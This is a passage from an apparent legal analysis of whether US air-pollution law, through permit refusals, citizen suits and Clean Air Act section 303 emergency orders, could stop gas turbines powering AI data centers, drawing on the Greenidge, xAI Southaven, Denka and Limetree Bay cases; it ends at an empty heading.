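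An owner who kept the turbines running after officials terminated the permit could face federal penalties of more than $120,000 a day. That is a small sum for a large AI company, so officials might also need an injunction.

### When the EPA acts without the state

The EPA can start the process itself under section 505(e) of the Clean Air Act if it finds cause to end or change a permit. It must first notify the state and the owner in writing and give the state 90 days to propose a decision. The EPA can extend this deadline by another 90 days if the state needs a new application or more information.

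The EPA then has 90 days to review the state's proposal. If it objects, the state gets 90 days to resolve the objection. The EPA itself can terminate the permit only if the state misses one of its deadlines or fails to resolve the objection. It must first give the owner at least 30 days' notice and a chance to comment and have a hearing.

If a state ignored the first notice, the EPA could act after about three months, plus the time taken by comments and the hearing. A state that wanted to protect the plant could delay the EPA longer by cooperating slowly and using every step, which would take nine months, or a year with the extension. The owner could then go to court. The procedure may work for a dispute over what a permit should contain, but it is far too slow for an emergency. Section 303 of the Clean Air Act provides a separate power for emergencies.

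### Greenidge

The most instructive attempt so far to refuse to renew the air permit of a plant that powers its own computers involves Greenidge Generation, which mines bitcoin at a former coal plant it owns on Seneca Lake in New York. Greenidge converted the plant to gas in 2017 and added an on-site data center in 2020, according to the local news report *New York reverses course, grants Greenidge new air permit amid fierce backlash*. The computers take their power behind the meter, but the plant can also sell electricity to the grid.

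The plant's Title V permit was due to expire in September 2021, but the plant kept running because Greenidge had applied for renewal. On June 30, 2022, New York's Department of Environmental Conservation refused the application under the state's climate law, which limits statewide greenhouse gas emissions. The law requires agencies to consider whether a decision would be inconsistent with those limits. If it would, they must justify the decision in detail and identify alternatives or ways to reduce the harm.

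Greenidge appealed within the department, where an administrative law judge ruled in September 2023 that the climate law allowed the department to refuse a renewal and that renewing Greenidge's permit was inconsistent with the limits. The judge left open whether the renewal might still be justified. On May 8, 2024, a regional director of the department canceled the hearing on that question and upheld the refusal. She found that Greenidge had the burden of proof and had not met it, according to Earthjustice's *Another Decision Upholds Denial of Cryptominer Greenidge Generation’s Air Permit*. The plant was still running then, 22 months after the first refusal.

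Greenidge sued in August 2024 and asked for a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction. On November 14, a judge of the New York Supreme Court, a trial court, ruled that the department had authority to refuse the permit and had reasonably found the renewal inconsistent with the climate limits. But the department had not assessed whether the plant's operation was justified, according to Climate Litigation Database's *Greenidge Generation LLC v. New York State Department of Environmental Conservation*, so the judge annulled the refusal and sent the application back to the department. Earthjustice's *New York Supreme Court Upholds DEC’s Authority to Enforce Climate Law* records that opponents of the plant welcomed the ruling on authority, though several complained that Greenidge could go on operating.

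A November 2025 settlement ended the dispute. It provided for a new five-year permit, subject to public comment, that would cut the plant's permitted greenhouse gas emissions 44 percent by 2030. Greenidge said the permit would also require a 25 percent cut from its actual emissions. The company withdrew its appeal against the ruling on the department's authority, and the appeals court dismissed the case on February 11, 2026.

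The case gives some support for a state's authority to refuse to renew a running plant's air permit under a state law that goes beyond federal pollution rules. But the ruling came from a trial court, and the settlement ended the appeal before a higher court could rule. Many states also have no comparable climate law. The court agreed with the department about its authority and the plant's emissions, but ruled against it because it had skipped a step the statute required.

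The refusal never forced Greenidge to stop operating, and more than three years and four months passed before the settlement. The delay came partly from New York's generous rule on expired permits and partly from the department's several stages of appeal. Another state might move faster, but a large AI company could afford at least as much litigation as a bitcoin miner, and would presumably also ask a court to let its turbines run until the case was over.

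Greenidge argued that its plant served the public because it could cut back its mining and send electricity to the grid within minutes when demand was high. An islanded data center has no line to the grid, so it cannot make that argument, which might leave it with a weaker case than Greenidge when an agency asks whether its emissions are justified.

### Why fear of an AI system is not a ground

None of these rules allows an agency to revoke an air permit because it fears what the data center's computers are doing. The grounds for revocation all concern pollution law, and a dangerous AI system does not change a turbine's emissions. If an agency gave the AI system as its reason, a court would very likely overturn the revocation.

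An official could instead look for a real violation. A large gas plant has many permit conditions and may well have violated one. The court rejected Greenidge's argument that the department had decided "behind closed doors" that cryptocurrency mining was an undesirable use of electricity. An agency's dislike of a data center might therefore do little to weaken a well-supported pollution case. But courts sometimes question an agency's stated reason. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court blocked a federal agency from adding a citizenship question to the census because the reason it gave was contrived. And if the owner fixed the violation, the agency would lose much of its case for revocation, however dangerous the AI system was.

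In New York, the use of the electricity might matter to a permit renewal, but only if the department first finds that the plant's emissions conflict with the climate limits. The administrative law judge in the Greenidge case ruled that cryptocurrency mining was irrelevant to whether the plant's emissions fitted those limits, but that the department could consider the plant's purpose when deciding whether renewal was justified despite a conflict. By the same reasoning, the state could ask whether an AI data center's work justified its emissions, and evidence that the work was dangerous might count against renewal. The settlement left undecided whether Greenidge's purpose justified renewal.

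A legislature could directly restrict air permits based on how a plant's power is used. In November 2022, New York imposed a two-year moratorium on new and renewed air permits for fossil-fueled plants that power their own cryptocurrency mining. The moratorium did not cover applications already on file, including Greenidge's, but the department still cited it in support of the 2024 refusal. A state could pass a similar law for plants that power certain AI systems. Such a law would quickly block new plants. To stop existing ones, it would also have to end their right to keep running while a renewal application is pending.

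## Turbines run without an air permit: the Southaven case

Since August 2025, xAI has run gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without air permits. The trailer-mounted turbines power Colossus 2, a data center across the state line in Memphis, Tennessee, that runs the chatbot Grok. SpaceX, another of Elon Musk's companies, acquired xAI in early 2026 and later renamed it SpaceXAI. The NAACP, a national civil rights organization, has asked a federal court to shut the turbines down. The case tests whether private groups can stop a large AI data center's power supply when the state and federal governments want the turbines to keep running.

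### The state's letter and the permanent permit

The turbines belong to MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary. In a letter of July 29, 2025, the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality agreed that they were mobile sources and needed no air permit as long as each stayed on a portable unit and left the site within twelve months. It asked MZX to limit their emissions with the extra controls available for portable turbines. The Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026), a settlement between the state and the company, recounts the letter and lists when each turbine arrived. The first three came on August 1. There were 18 by the end of August and 27 by early January 2026.

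MZX also sought a preconstruction permit for 41 permanent turbines on the same site. The state's permit board granted it on March 11, 2026, after about seven months, and opponents appealed in April. The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026), which with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, argued that the plant would be one of the largest sources of smog-forming pollution in an area that already fails federal smog standards. xAI replied that the area officially meets them. Both may be right, because an area's official status does not change automatically when monitors record more pollution. *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the board upheld the permit after a hearing on November 9 and 10.

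That permit does not cover the turbines on trailers. Supply problems have delayed some of the permanent turbines, so xAI has needed the temporary ones for longer than the state first expected. Tennessee's regulators cannot withhold a permit because the plant is in Mississippi, although some of its pollution crosses into Tennessee.

### Mobile or stationary

Mississippi's rules exempt mobile sources from air permits. The department applied that exemption to turbines that can travel by road but stay in place while they run. The NAACP argued that machines weighing 200,000 pounds each and measuring more than 100 feet long were not mobile, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026).

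Federal standards for new turbines support the NAACP's position. Under these standards, a turbine is stationary if it does not propel itself and is not meant to move while working, even if it is "mounted on a vehicle for portability". The Clean Air Act's category for portable engines, called nonroad engines, excludes any engine that the standards for new stationary sources already cover. The NAACP relies on both points in its *Complaint* (2026).

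The EPA's general definition of a nonroad engine, in 40 CFR 1068.30, also excludes a portable engine that stays in one place for more than 12 consecutive months. If the owner replaces it with another engine that does the same job, the replacement's time counts toward the same 12 months. Mississippi instead gave each turbine its own 12 months. Under that approach, a company could power a site with mobile turbines indefinitely by replacing them every year.

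On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown of the federal district court in northern Mississippi rejected the state's reading. She held that the turbines "are not 'mobile sources' under Mississippi's SIP", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). A SIP, or state implementation plan, is a state's own set of air-quality rules. The EPA's approval makes the plan enforceable as federal law, so a federal court can interpret it without being bound by the state agency's view.

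Judge Brown was ruling on xAI's motion to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that the NAACP's factual claims were true, and she did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* overstates the decision when it describes her as ruling that the plant likely violated state rules. But the mobile-source exemption was xAI's main defense for running without permits. The NAACP still has to prove that the plant was large enough to need a major-source permit. It estimates that the first 27 turbines could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, nearly seven times the 250-ton threshold, so it could win on this point even if its estimate is far too high.

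The EPA itself plans to class some turbines as mobile sources. To do so, it would have to avoid the exclusion in the Act, most likely by removing those turbines from the standards for new stationary sources. In January 2026 it took the opposite position. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* includes thermal drone footage of the Southaven turbines running nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits first.

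A new EPA rule would probably not excuse past violations, and it would not automatically change Mississippi's plan, which stays in force until the EPA approves a revision. The rule would matter more for future sites, because a data center powered entirely by turbines that the law treated as mobile might have no air permit for officials to refuse or revoke.

### The NAACP's citizen suit

The NAACP gave notice of its claims on February 13, 2026, and sued on April 14, as soon as the 60-day wait ended. The wait applies to claims that a plant has broken an emission standard or limit. A citizen suit over building a major source without a preconstruction permit has no waiting period, but the NAACP brought several kinds of claim together.

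Anyone may bring a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act, but the Constitution requires a plaintiff in federal court to show some harm of its own. An organization can meet this requirement by showing harm to its members. The NAACP's complaint describes a nurse who rents a home less than a mile from the turbines, hears them indoors and has had to wear earplugs at night. It also describes a couple who worry about one spouse's breathing problems and use their gazebo less than they would like.

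The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until xAI has the required permits and pollution controls, and to impose civil penalties. It also alleges violations of separate federal rules on hazardous pollutants such as formaldehyde. Those claims would remain even if xAI won the argument about state permits.

A state's approval of a plant does not prevent a citizen suit. Neither Mississippi nor the EPA has blocked the NAACP's suit by suing xAI first. Even when a government does sue, the private group can usually join its case. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* notes that a ruling for the NAACP would confirm that private groups may sue over a plant that regulators had accepted. Mississippi argues that the suit threatens its ability to regulate the state's environment, according to Hardiman's *State of Mississippi defends Elon Musk’s Southaven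 turbines*.

On May 6 the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continued. The NAACP (2026) complained that xAI had responded to its February notice by bringing in more turbines. The inventory in the agreed order supports this claim, showing that the number of turbines had doubled from 27 to 54 by May 6.

The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for August 24, but in mid-October xAI still described the hearing as "looming". A dispute over whether the federal government could end the case took up much of the time in between.

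### The government's attempt to end the suit

On June 15, 2026, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff and then to dismiss it. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA administrator intervene in a citizen suit "as a matter of right at any time". The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) argues that an intervenor has all the rights of an original party. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a plaintiff may drop a case before the defendant files an answer or a motion for summary judgment, and xAI had filed neither. If this argument is right, the judge could not refuse the dismissal or examine the government's reasons for it.

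The original motion left out the EPA administrator, the official with the right to intervene. The department added him in July, correcting what *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI* (Kanu and Wittenberg, 2026) calls an apparent mistake.

A more serious weakness is that a plaintiff can ordinarily drop only its own claims. The department relied on *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to intervene in a private fraud suit and dismiss it. But that suit arose under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf and expressly allows the government to dismiss their suits over their objection. The Clean Air Act has no such provision.

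The department also relied on Article II of the Constitution, which gives the president the executive power and the duty to ensure that the laws are carried out. Penalties in a citizen suit go to the US Treasury, not the plaintiff, so the department argued that seeking them is a form of law enforcement and that the executive branch must be able to stop it.

In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let private plaintiffs seek such penalties because penalties deter pollution that harms them. The court did not decide the Article II question. Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, complaining that citizen suits hand private citizens "the function of enforcing the law". Richard Lazarus, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that the court is more like Scalia's court now than when Scalia served on it. The NAACP could therefore win in the lower courts and still lose at the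 Supreme Court.

The department maintained that its reasons were legally irrelevant but set them out at length. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, declared that Grok was one of three leading models suited to critical work on both secret and top-secret networks. He said it had also helped US forces direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Governor Tate Reeves of Mississippi wrote that a shutdown would cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy", Our Tupelo reported.

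The judge took four months to rule on the motion. According to *Trump Admin Backs Musk in Data Center Fight against NAACP* (Moltzen, 2026), the government pressed her either to let it join the case or to pause the case so that it could appeal. On September 18, the government went to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and argued that her delay amounted to a refusal. The appeals court declined to pause the case.

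On October 19 Judge Brown ruled that the EPA administrator could intervene but that the Clean Air Act did not let him end the suit on his own. She also found the September appeal premature, according to The Dispute Index's *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit* (2026).

Judge Brown gave the government until October 23 to file a formal pleading if it wanted to take part. The government used the pleading to bring its own claim, called a crossclaim, against the NAACP. Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports that the government is asking the judge to declare that the suit cannot proceed over its objection, which she had rejected four days earlier.

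Her October 30 ruling also rejected xAI's argument that citizen suits violate Article II. She reasoned that the plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves, so they are not using the government's executive power. She is therefore unlikely to grant the crossclaim, but a final judgment against the government might give it a clearer route to appeal.

In late November, the October 30 ruling was the newest entry on Earthjustice's list of developments in the case. The list included no decision on the crossclaim, the appeal or the injunction.

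### The agreed order of July 30, 2026

While the court considered these motions, Mississippi and MZX agreed on a timetable for removing the turbines. The July 30 order lists 69 turbines, with a total expected output of about 1,700 megawatts, and sets a retirement date for each. It also bars MZX from bringing in more mobile turbines after July 15. The last nine, which can produce 270 megawatts, arrived between July 9 and July 15.

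The retirement dates in the order's appendix add up to this schedule:

| Retirement month | Turbines retiring | Expected output retiring (MW) | Output remaining (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 11 | 273 | 1,429 |
| December 2026 | 16 | 232 | 1,197 |
| March 2027 | 7 | 210 | 987 |
| April 2027 | 11 | 295 | 692 |
| May 2027 | 13 | 377 | 315 |
| June 2027 | 2 | 45 | 270 |
| July 2027 | 9 | 270 | 0 |

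xAI appears to have met the first deadlines. It told the Fifth Circuit on October 12 that it had shut down and removed "nearly a dozen" turbines, which fits the 11 due to retire in August. The order still allowed the other 58 to run in early December.

Most of the turbines must retire at the end of the twelve months that the state's 2025 letter allowed. However, 13 of the site's 14 Titan 130 turbines, which are smaller than the others, may run until December 31, 2026. Three of these 13 had arrived on August 1, 2025, so their twelve months were about to run out when the state signed the order, which extended their time to 17 months.

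The state justified the extension partly by the delays to the permanent turbines and partly by the Titans' pollution controls, which can meet the limits in the permanent plant's permit. But the 14 Titans together supply only 182 megawatts. The other 55 turbines have simpler controls that use purified water, and 42 of those may run into 2027. Because each turbine has its own deadline, xAI can use mobile turbines at the site for almost two years, from August 2025 to July 2027.

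In the order, the state agrees that running the turbines without permits "has not violated Mississippi air permitting requirements" and will not violate them before the turbines' retirement dates, provided MZX meets the order's conditions. MZX must keep the pollution controls running, report every two weeks on which turbines it has shut down, and test the Titans' emissions. If it breaks a condition for a particular turbine, that turbine immediately stops counting as a mobile source and needs the permits required for a stationary source.

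If a turbine lost its mobile status and MZX kept running it, MZX would be operating it without a permit. The loss would not physically stop the turbine or directly require MZX to stop it, so the state would have to bring an enforcement case. The order sets no fine in advance. If the permanent turbines fell further behind schedule, the state could also agree to later dates, as it has already done for the Titans.

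A poorly drafted sentence in the order denies MZX permission to run any turbine past its deadline, "with the exception of" the 13 Titans, so MZX could argue that it may keep running them after December 31. But another clause requires every turbine to stop by its retirement date, so the exception probably refers to the original twelve-month limit.

The order does not bind the NAACP, and it does not block the citizen suit because it is an administrative settlement, not a court case. Judge Brown's October 30 ruling also undermines the order's legal basis. If she is right, the turbines never had the mobile status that MZX would lose by breaking the order's conditions.

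### Whether a judge would stop the turbines

A federal judge does not have to close a plant just because it lacks a permit. To get a preliminary injunction, the NAACP must show that it is likely to win the case and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction. It must also show that the balance of harms favors it and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

The October 30 ruling makes it much easier for the NAACP to show that it is likely to win. The NAACP can also argue that money does not undo damage to its members' lungs. xAI disputes that there is such damage, and told the Fifth Circuit that monitoring and modeling showed the turbines had not caused, and would not cause, violations of federal air standards.

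On the balance of harms, xAI claims that Grok "would effectively cease to function" and that the company would lose billions of dollars, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). xAI also says in its brief that the Southaven facilities support other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. A shutdown could therefore affect AI developers that have no part in the dispute.

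The military evidence may be the NAACP's biggest problem. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), a case about harm to whales from Navy sonar. It lifted restrictions on the sonar because it gave the Navy's need for realistic training more weight than the harm to whales. In *Weinberger v. Romero-Barcelo* (1982), the Navy had been firing ordnance into the sea off Puerto Rico without a water pollution permit. The Court held that the trial judge could let the training continue while the Navy applied for one.

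Both cases concerned the armed forces' own operations, whereas xAI is a private supplier with many other customers. Judge Brown could ask how much of the site's computing the military needs and allow enough turbines to run to power it. She could also order the turbines to stop in stages, or require better pollution controls in the meantime.

xAI's agreement with the state helps and hurts it here. By accepting a retirement date for every turbine, the company has shown that it can plan for their removal, which weakens its warnings about a shutdown if the permanent turbines are ready. But the schedule also makes an injunction less urgent. If the last mobile turbine leaves in July 2027 as planned, there may be nothing left for an injunction to stop, though the NAACP could still seek penalties for past violations. Each month of delay in court therefore favors xAI.

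A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally post a bond to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction later proves wrong. The NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) addresses both the bond and the test for granting an injunction. Judges often require only a token bond from environmental groups. A bond based on the billions that xAI says it would lose would make the injunction impossible to obtain in practice.

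If the judge granted the injunction, it could take effect the same day. It would bind both xAI, which runs the computers, and MZX, which owns the turbines. The judge could also forbid them to bring in other unpermitted generators. xAI could appeal immediately and ask the Fifth Circuit to suspend the injunction during the appeal.

A judge weighing the public interest can consider much more than pollution, so this is one of the few places in air pollution law where the danger of an AI system might properly count. An agency cannot revoke an air permit because of what a data center's computers do. If xAI can argue that Grok's usefulness is a reason to keep the turbines running, a plaintiff could presumably offer evidence that a system was dangerous as a reason to stop them. The plaintiff would still need a likely violation of pollution law. If the federal government changed its mind about Grok,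 it could itself sue xAI over the same violation and ask for an injunction.

### What the penalties would cost

The NAACP is seeking penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation. One violation lasting a full year would bring about $45 million in penalties, or about 0.2 percent of the $20 billion xAI is reportedly investing in its Mississippi data centers.

If all 69 turbines ran at their expected output, they would produce nearly 41,000 megawatt-hours a day. The penalty would then add about $3 per megawatt-hour, much less than the cost of the gas. A company that valued the computing highly would pay the penalty and keep running the turbines.

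The total could be much higher, because the Act's maximum applies to each violation. If a court treated each of the first 27 turbines as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year. The court could also count breaches of different requirements separately. But these are upper limits, and a judge must consider factors such as the company's size, its good faith and the money it saved by not complying. xAI would surely cite the state's letter as evidence of good faith.

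If xAI ignored an injunction, the judge could hold the company in contempt and raise the fines until it complied. Those fines could exceed the Clean Air Act's daily maximum.

### The residents' noise suit

People who live near the turbines filed a separate lawsuit over the noise, a proposed class action, in federal court in June 2026. They allege that the plant has reduced their quality of life and the value of their homes (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*). In July, xAI and SpaceX asked the court to dismiss several of the claims (Law360, *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*). The residents agreed in August to drop SpaceX from the case but not the other defendants. Law360's *Residents Ask To Drop SpaceX From Data Center Noise Suit* describes their claim as public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights that the public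 shares.

A nuisance claim does not depend on whether a turbine is mobile or has a permit, so the permanent plant could face the same complaint. Judges can order a company to stop a nuisance, but when the business is valuable they often award money or a partial remedy instead. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court let a cement plant keep running if it paid its neighbors permanent damages. The Southaven residents may be more likely to win compensation or sound barriers than a shutdown.

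## Emergency orders against dangerous pollution

Section 303 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA order a polluter to stop at once, before any hearing. Such an order is much faster than revoking a permit or waiting for a court to decide a citizen suit, but the EPA needs evidence that the pollution is dangerous. By 2021 the agency had used this power to shut down polluters only a handful of times, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden EPA Sends Early Signal of Tough Pollution Enforcement* (2021).

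### How a section 303 order works

The EPA must first have evidence that a source of pollution "is presenting an imminent and substantial endangerment" to public health, public welfare or the environment. The agency interprets this phrase broadly in its 1999 staff guidance, *Section 303 of the Clean Air Act*. An endangerment can be either actual or threatened harm. It is imminent if the risk exists now, even if people would not fall ill until years later. It is substantial if there is reasonable cause for concern. Witness statements, medical reports or expert opinion may be enough evidence, and the EPA does not have to estimate how many people will be hurt.

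A court might read Section 303 more strictly than the EPA does. The EPA relies heavily on rulings about hazardous waste, where one statute covers waste that "may present" an endangerment, whereas Section 303 requires that the source "is presenting" one. The EPA argues that Congress intended no real difference, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

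Before acting, the EPA must try to confirm that its information is accurate and consult state and local authorities, who cannot veto the action. Until 1990, the EPA could use section 303 only if those authorities had failed to act, and its orders lapsed after 24 hours unless it sued, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*.

The EPA can then ask a federal court to restrain the polluter. If a lawsuit would be too slow to protect the public, the agency can issue its own order, which takes effect immediately and lasts up to 60 days. If the EPA sues within that time, the order continues for another 14 days, and the court can extend it further. The EPA can therefore close a plant for up to 74 days without a judge's approval.

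The owner might persuade a judge to intervene sooner. According to the 1999 guidance, a company cannot challenge an order until the EPA tries to enforce it. That is doubtful after *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), in which the Supreme Court let landowners challenge a similar Clean Water Act order before any enforcement. The owner would still have to obey the order unless the court suspended it. Knowingly violating a section 303 order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison, which might worry a wealthy company's executives more than daily fines would.

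An order can bind anyone "causing or contributing to" the pollution, which clearly includes the company that runs the turbines. The EPA reads "contributing" so broadly that it might also try to include a data center that buys all of the turbines' power. Because the section covers a combination of sources, "including moving sources", the EPA would not have to settle whether trailer-mounted turbines are mobile or stationary, a question the court has had to settle in the Southaven case. One order could also stop both the turbines and the backup diesel generators if together they endangered people.

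An emergency order would not stop a data center from using batteries or grid power. The EPA expects courts to ask whether its response was proportional to the danger. If better pollution controls or running only half the turbines would solve the problem, the agency would have trouble defending a complete shutdown.

### Plants that comply with their permits

Section 303 applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Clean Air Act, so the EPA considers a valid permit no defense. Its guidance gives the example of a power plant whose sulfur dioxide endangers people even though its emissions are within legal limits.

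The EPA tried to apply this view to Denka, a company that made neoprene, a synthetic rubber, in LaPlace, Louisiana. Denka was meeting its permit limits for chloroprene, which the EPA considers likely to cause cancer. The agency estimated that breathing an average of 0.2 micrograms per cubic meter for 70 years would create a 1-in-10,000 risk of cancer. Concentrations around the plant averaged more than seven times that level, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer LLC*. In its complaint, the Justice Department (2023) asked a federal court to make Denka reduce its emissions immediately.

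Denka replied that the EPA should use its ordinary rulemaking process. The agency had recently proposed stricter limits that gave the company two years to comply. Denka argued that the EPA could allow so much time only if it had found no imminent danger, according to *EPA Plant Shutdown Appeal Heats Up* (2023), an account of the case by the law firm Williams Mullen.

The government requested a preliminary injunction in March 2023. The judge was due to consider the request in June but delayed doing so until August at Denka's request. The Justice Department dropped the case in March 2025, before the court had decided whether a plant that met its permit limits could present an imminent endangerment. The EPA had chosen to sue instead of issuing its own order, so Denka could keep operating throughout.

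The EPA would probably find it harder to act against a permitted gas plant than against Denka. Gas turbines emit some formaldehyde, which causes cancer, and the EPA's guidance lists long-term exposure to a carcinogen as a possible ground for action. But the agency would need evidence that people nearby were breathing dangerous amounts, and a modern plant with good controls might never emit enough to cause that.

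### Danger from the computing itself

Section 303 almost certainly does not let the EPA shut down turbines on the ground that they power a dangerous AI system. The Clean Air Act defines an air pollutant as a substance or matter that enters the outdoor air, and computation is neither.

The best argument for a broader reading is that section 303 refers to a pollution *source* that presents an endangerment, and does not expressly require the pollution itself to be the danger. On this reading, a turbine that emitted any pollution could qualify if the computers it powered threatened the public. The Act also uses "welfare" broadly, to cover economic values and personal well-being.

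This argument is weak because the same sentence lets a court restrain only people who cause or contribute to "the alleged pollution". In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also required clear permission from Congress before the agency could claim a new power of great economic and political importance. Power over AI systems would surely be that important, and Congress was not thinking of them when it wrote section 303 in 1970 or expanded it in 1990.

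Section 303 might apply to computing that caused air pollution somewhere else. If an AI system controlled a chemical plant and its instructions led to a toxic release, the company running the system might be "causing or contributing to" the pollution. Because section 303 allows orders for any necessary action, the EPA could perhaps require the company to disconnect the system from the plant. This theory is untested. It would apply regardless of how the data center got its electricity, and it would not cover an AI system that was dangerous in some other way.

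### Limetree Bay

The EPA's 2021 order against the Limetree Bay oil refinery shows how the procedure works. The refinery, on St. Croix in the US Virgin Islands, had stopped processing oil in 2012. On February 1, 2021, one of its investors announced that the refinery was producing again. Three days later, an oily mist came out of a flare, a tall stack where the refinery burned excess gas. The mist settled on homes, cars and vegetable gardens. Many residents collect rainwater from their roofs for household use, and tests found contamination in at least 70 cisterns.

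EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) describes three more incidents. In April, gas going to the flare contained more than 565 times the permitted concentration of hydrogen sulfide, and three schools closed because of the smell. Fumes closed schools again in early May, and the governor activated the National Guard. On May 12, a fire broke out at the flare, and oil fell on another neighborhood.

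The company suspended production that evening. The next morning, May 13, it told the EPA that it had shut down all but one processing unit and expected to shut down the last that day. The EPA issued its order on May 14, less than two days after the fire but more than three months after the first oil release. The order barred the refinery from operating for up to 60 days unless the EPA agreed to an earlier restart. It also required independent audits and a plan to fix the problems. The director of a regional EPA division signed the order under delegated authority.

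The company had already stopped refining, so the case does not show what would happen if an owner resisted. Limetree's chief executive, Jeff Rinker, emphasized that the shutdown was voluntary, VI Consortium reported. In practice, the order prevented the company from restarting whenever it chose.

That protection was due to expire on July 13. The government sued on July 12, explaining in its complaint that the refinery could otherwise restart without warning. The company had submitted its audits, but the order did not require it to carry out the repair plan.

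By then, Limetree intended to close the refinery indefinitely. In the Justice Department's *Joint Stipulation* (2021), filed with the complaint, the company agreed to give 90 days' notice before any restart and to eliminate any imminent danger first. In its *Unopposed Motion to Stay All Deadlines* (2021), the department told the court that the agreement did not resolve the government's claims and asked for a 90-day pause. Because the company cooperated, the court did not have to rule on the EPA's evidence before the refinery stopped.

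The agreement confirmed that the EPA's order did not prevent Limetree from generating electricity for the site. The refinery had its own gas turbines, according to EPA's *Limetree Bay Terminals and Limetree Bay Refining, LLC*, and the order had listed a "power generation complex" among the refinery's operations. The EPA had closed the refinery because of its flare and the equipment that fed it, so it had little reason to stop the turbines. To close a data center's power plant, the agency would need evidence that the turbines or generators themselves were dangerous.

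A new owner bought the refinery at a bankruptcy auction in December 2021. The owner's dispute with the EPA over restarting the refinery led to the July 2023 appeals court ruling (King and Reilly, 2023). Because of that ruling, the agency later abandoned its policy on idle plants.

### State orders and pollution episodes

States have similar powers. Section 110(a)(2)(G) of the Clean Air Act requires each state implementation plan to provide authority comparable to that in section 303, and contingency plans for using it. State environmental agencies normally exercise this authority, which is separate from a governor's general emergency powers. In New York, the environmental commissioner can order someone to stop an activity that poses an imminent danger to health or welfare, and must offer a hearing within 15 days. The danger must relate to the commissioner's environmental powers, so this power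 would not cover a dangerous AI system either.

The contingency plans deal with pollution episodes, when still air traps emissions over a region. Subpart H of 40 CFR part 51, the federal rules for state plans, requires areas with a history of high pollution to prepare for them. Each plan must set at least two stages of response and specify what polluters must do at each. The rules suggest levels for three stages, called alert, warning and emergency. They also define levels of "significant harm" that the plans must prevent the air from reaching:

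| Pollutant and averaging time | Alert | Warning | Emergency | Significant harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen dioxide, 1 hour | 0.6 ppm | 1.2 ppm | 1.6 ppm | 2.0 ppm |
| Ozone, 1 hour (2 hours for significant harm) | 0.2 ppm | 0.4 ppm | 0.5 ppm | 0.6 ppm |
| Sulfur dioxide, 24 hours | 0.3 ppm | 0.6 ppm | 0.8 ppm | 1.0 ppm |
| Carbon monoxide, 8 hours | 15 ppm | 30 ppm | 40 ppm | 50 ppm |
| Particles (PM10), 24 hours | 350 µg/m³ | 420 µg/m³ | 500 µg/m³ | 600 µg/m³ |

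Under the suggested rules, officials declare a stage when a monitor reaches one of these levels and they expect the pollution to persist or get worse. The levels are very high by modern standards. For nitrogen dioxide, one of the main pollutants from gas turbines, even the alert level is six times the federal one-hour air quality standard. A data center's turbines are unlikely to cause an episode by themselves, but they might have to cut back during one caused mostly by other sources.

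Under the suggested measures, coal and oil power plants would reduce their emissions partly by shifting generation to plants outside the affected area, which requires a grid connection. An islanded data center has no outside plant to take over, so cutting its generation would mean cutting its computing once its batteries ran out. But the suggested measures do not list gas-fired power plants, so the effect on a data center would depend on how the state had written its own plan.

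The clearest example of a pollution episode stopping industry is from Birmingham, Alabama, where the EPA used section 303 itself. In November 1971, particle pollution there averaged 725 micrograms per cubic meter over 48 hours. On November 18, a federal court ordered cutbacks at 27 steelmaking facilities. The EPA did not have to show how much each facility had contributed. The weather improved the next day, and the court lifted the order.

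Allegheny County now uses a milder version near Pittsburgh. Under a 2021 rule for the Monongahela Valley, it issues a warning when fine particles exceed 35 micrograms per cubic meter over 24 hours and the county expects the pollution to continue. Industrial plants must then follow their prepared plans for reducing emissions. The county has issued these warnings repeatedly, but they generally do not require plants to close.

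### Requests to act against data-center turbines

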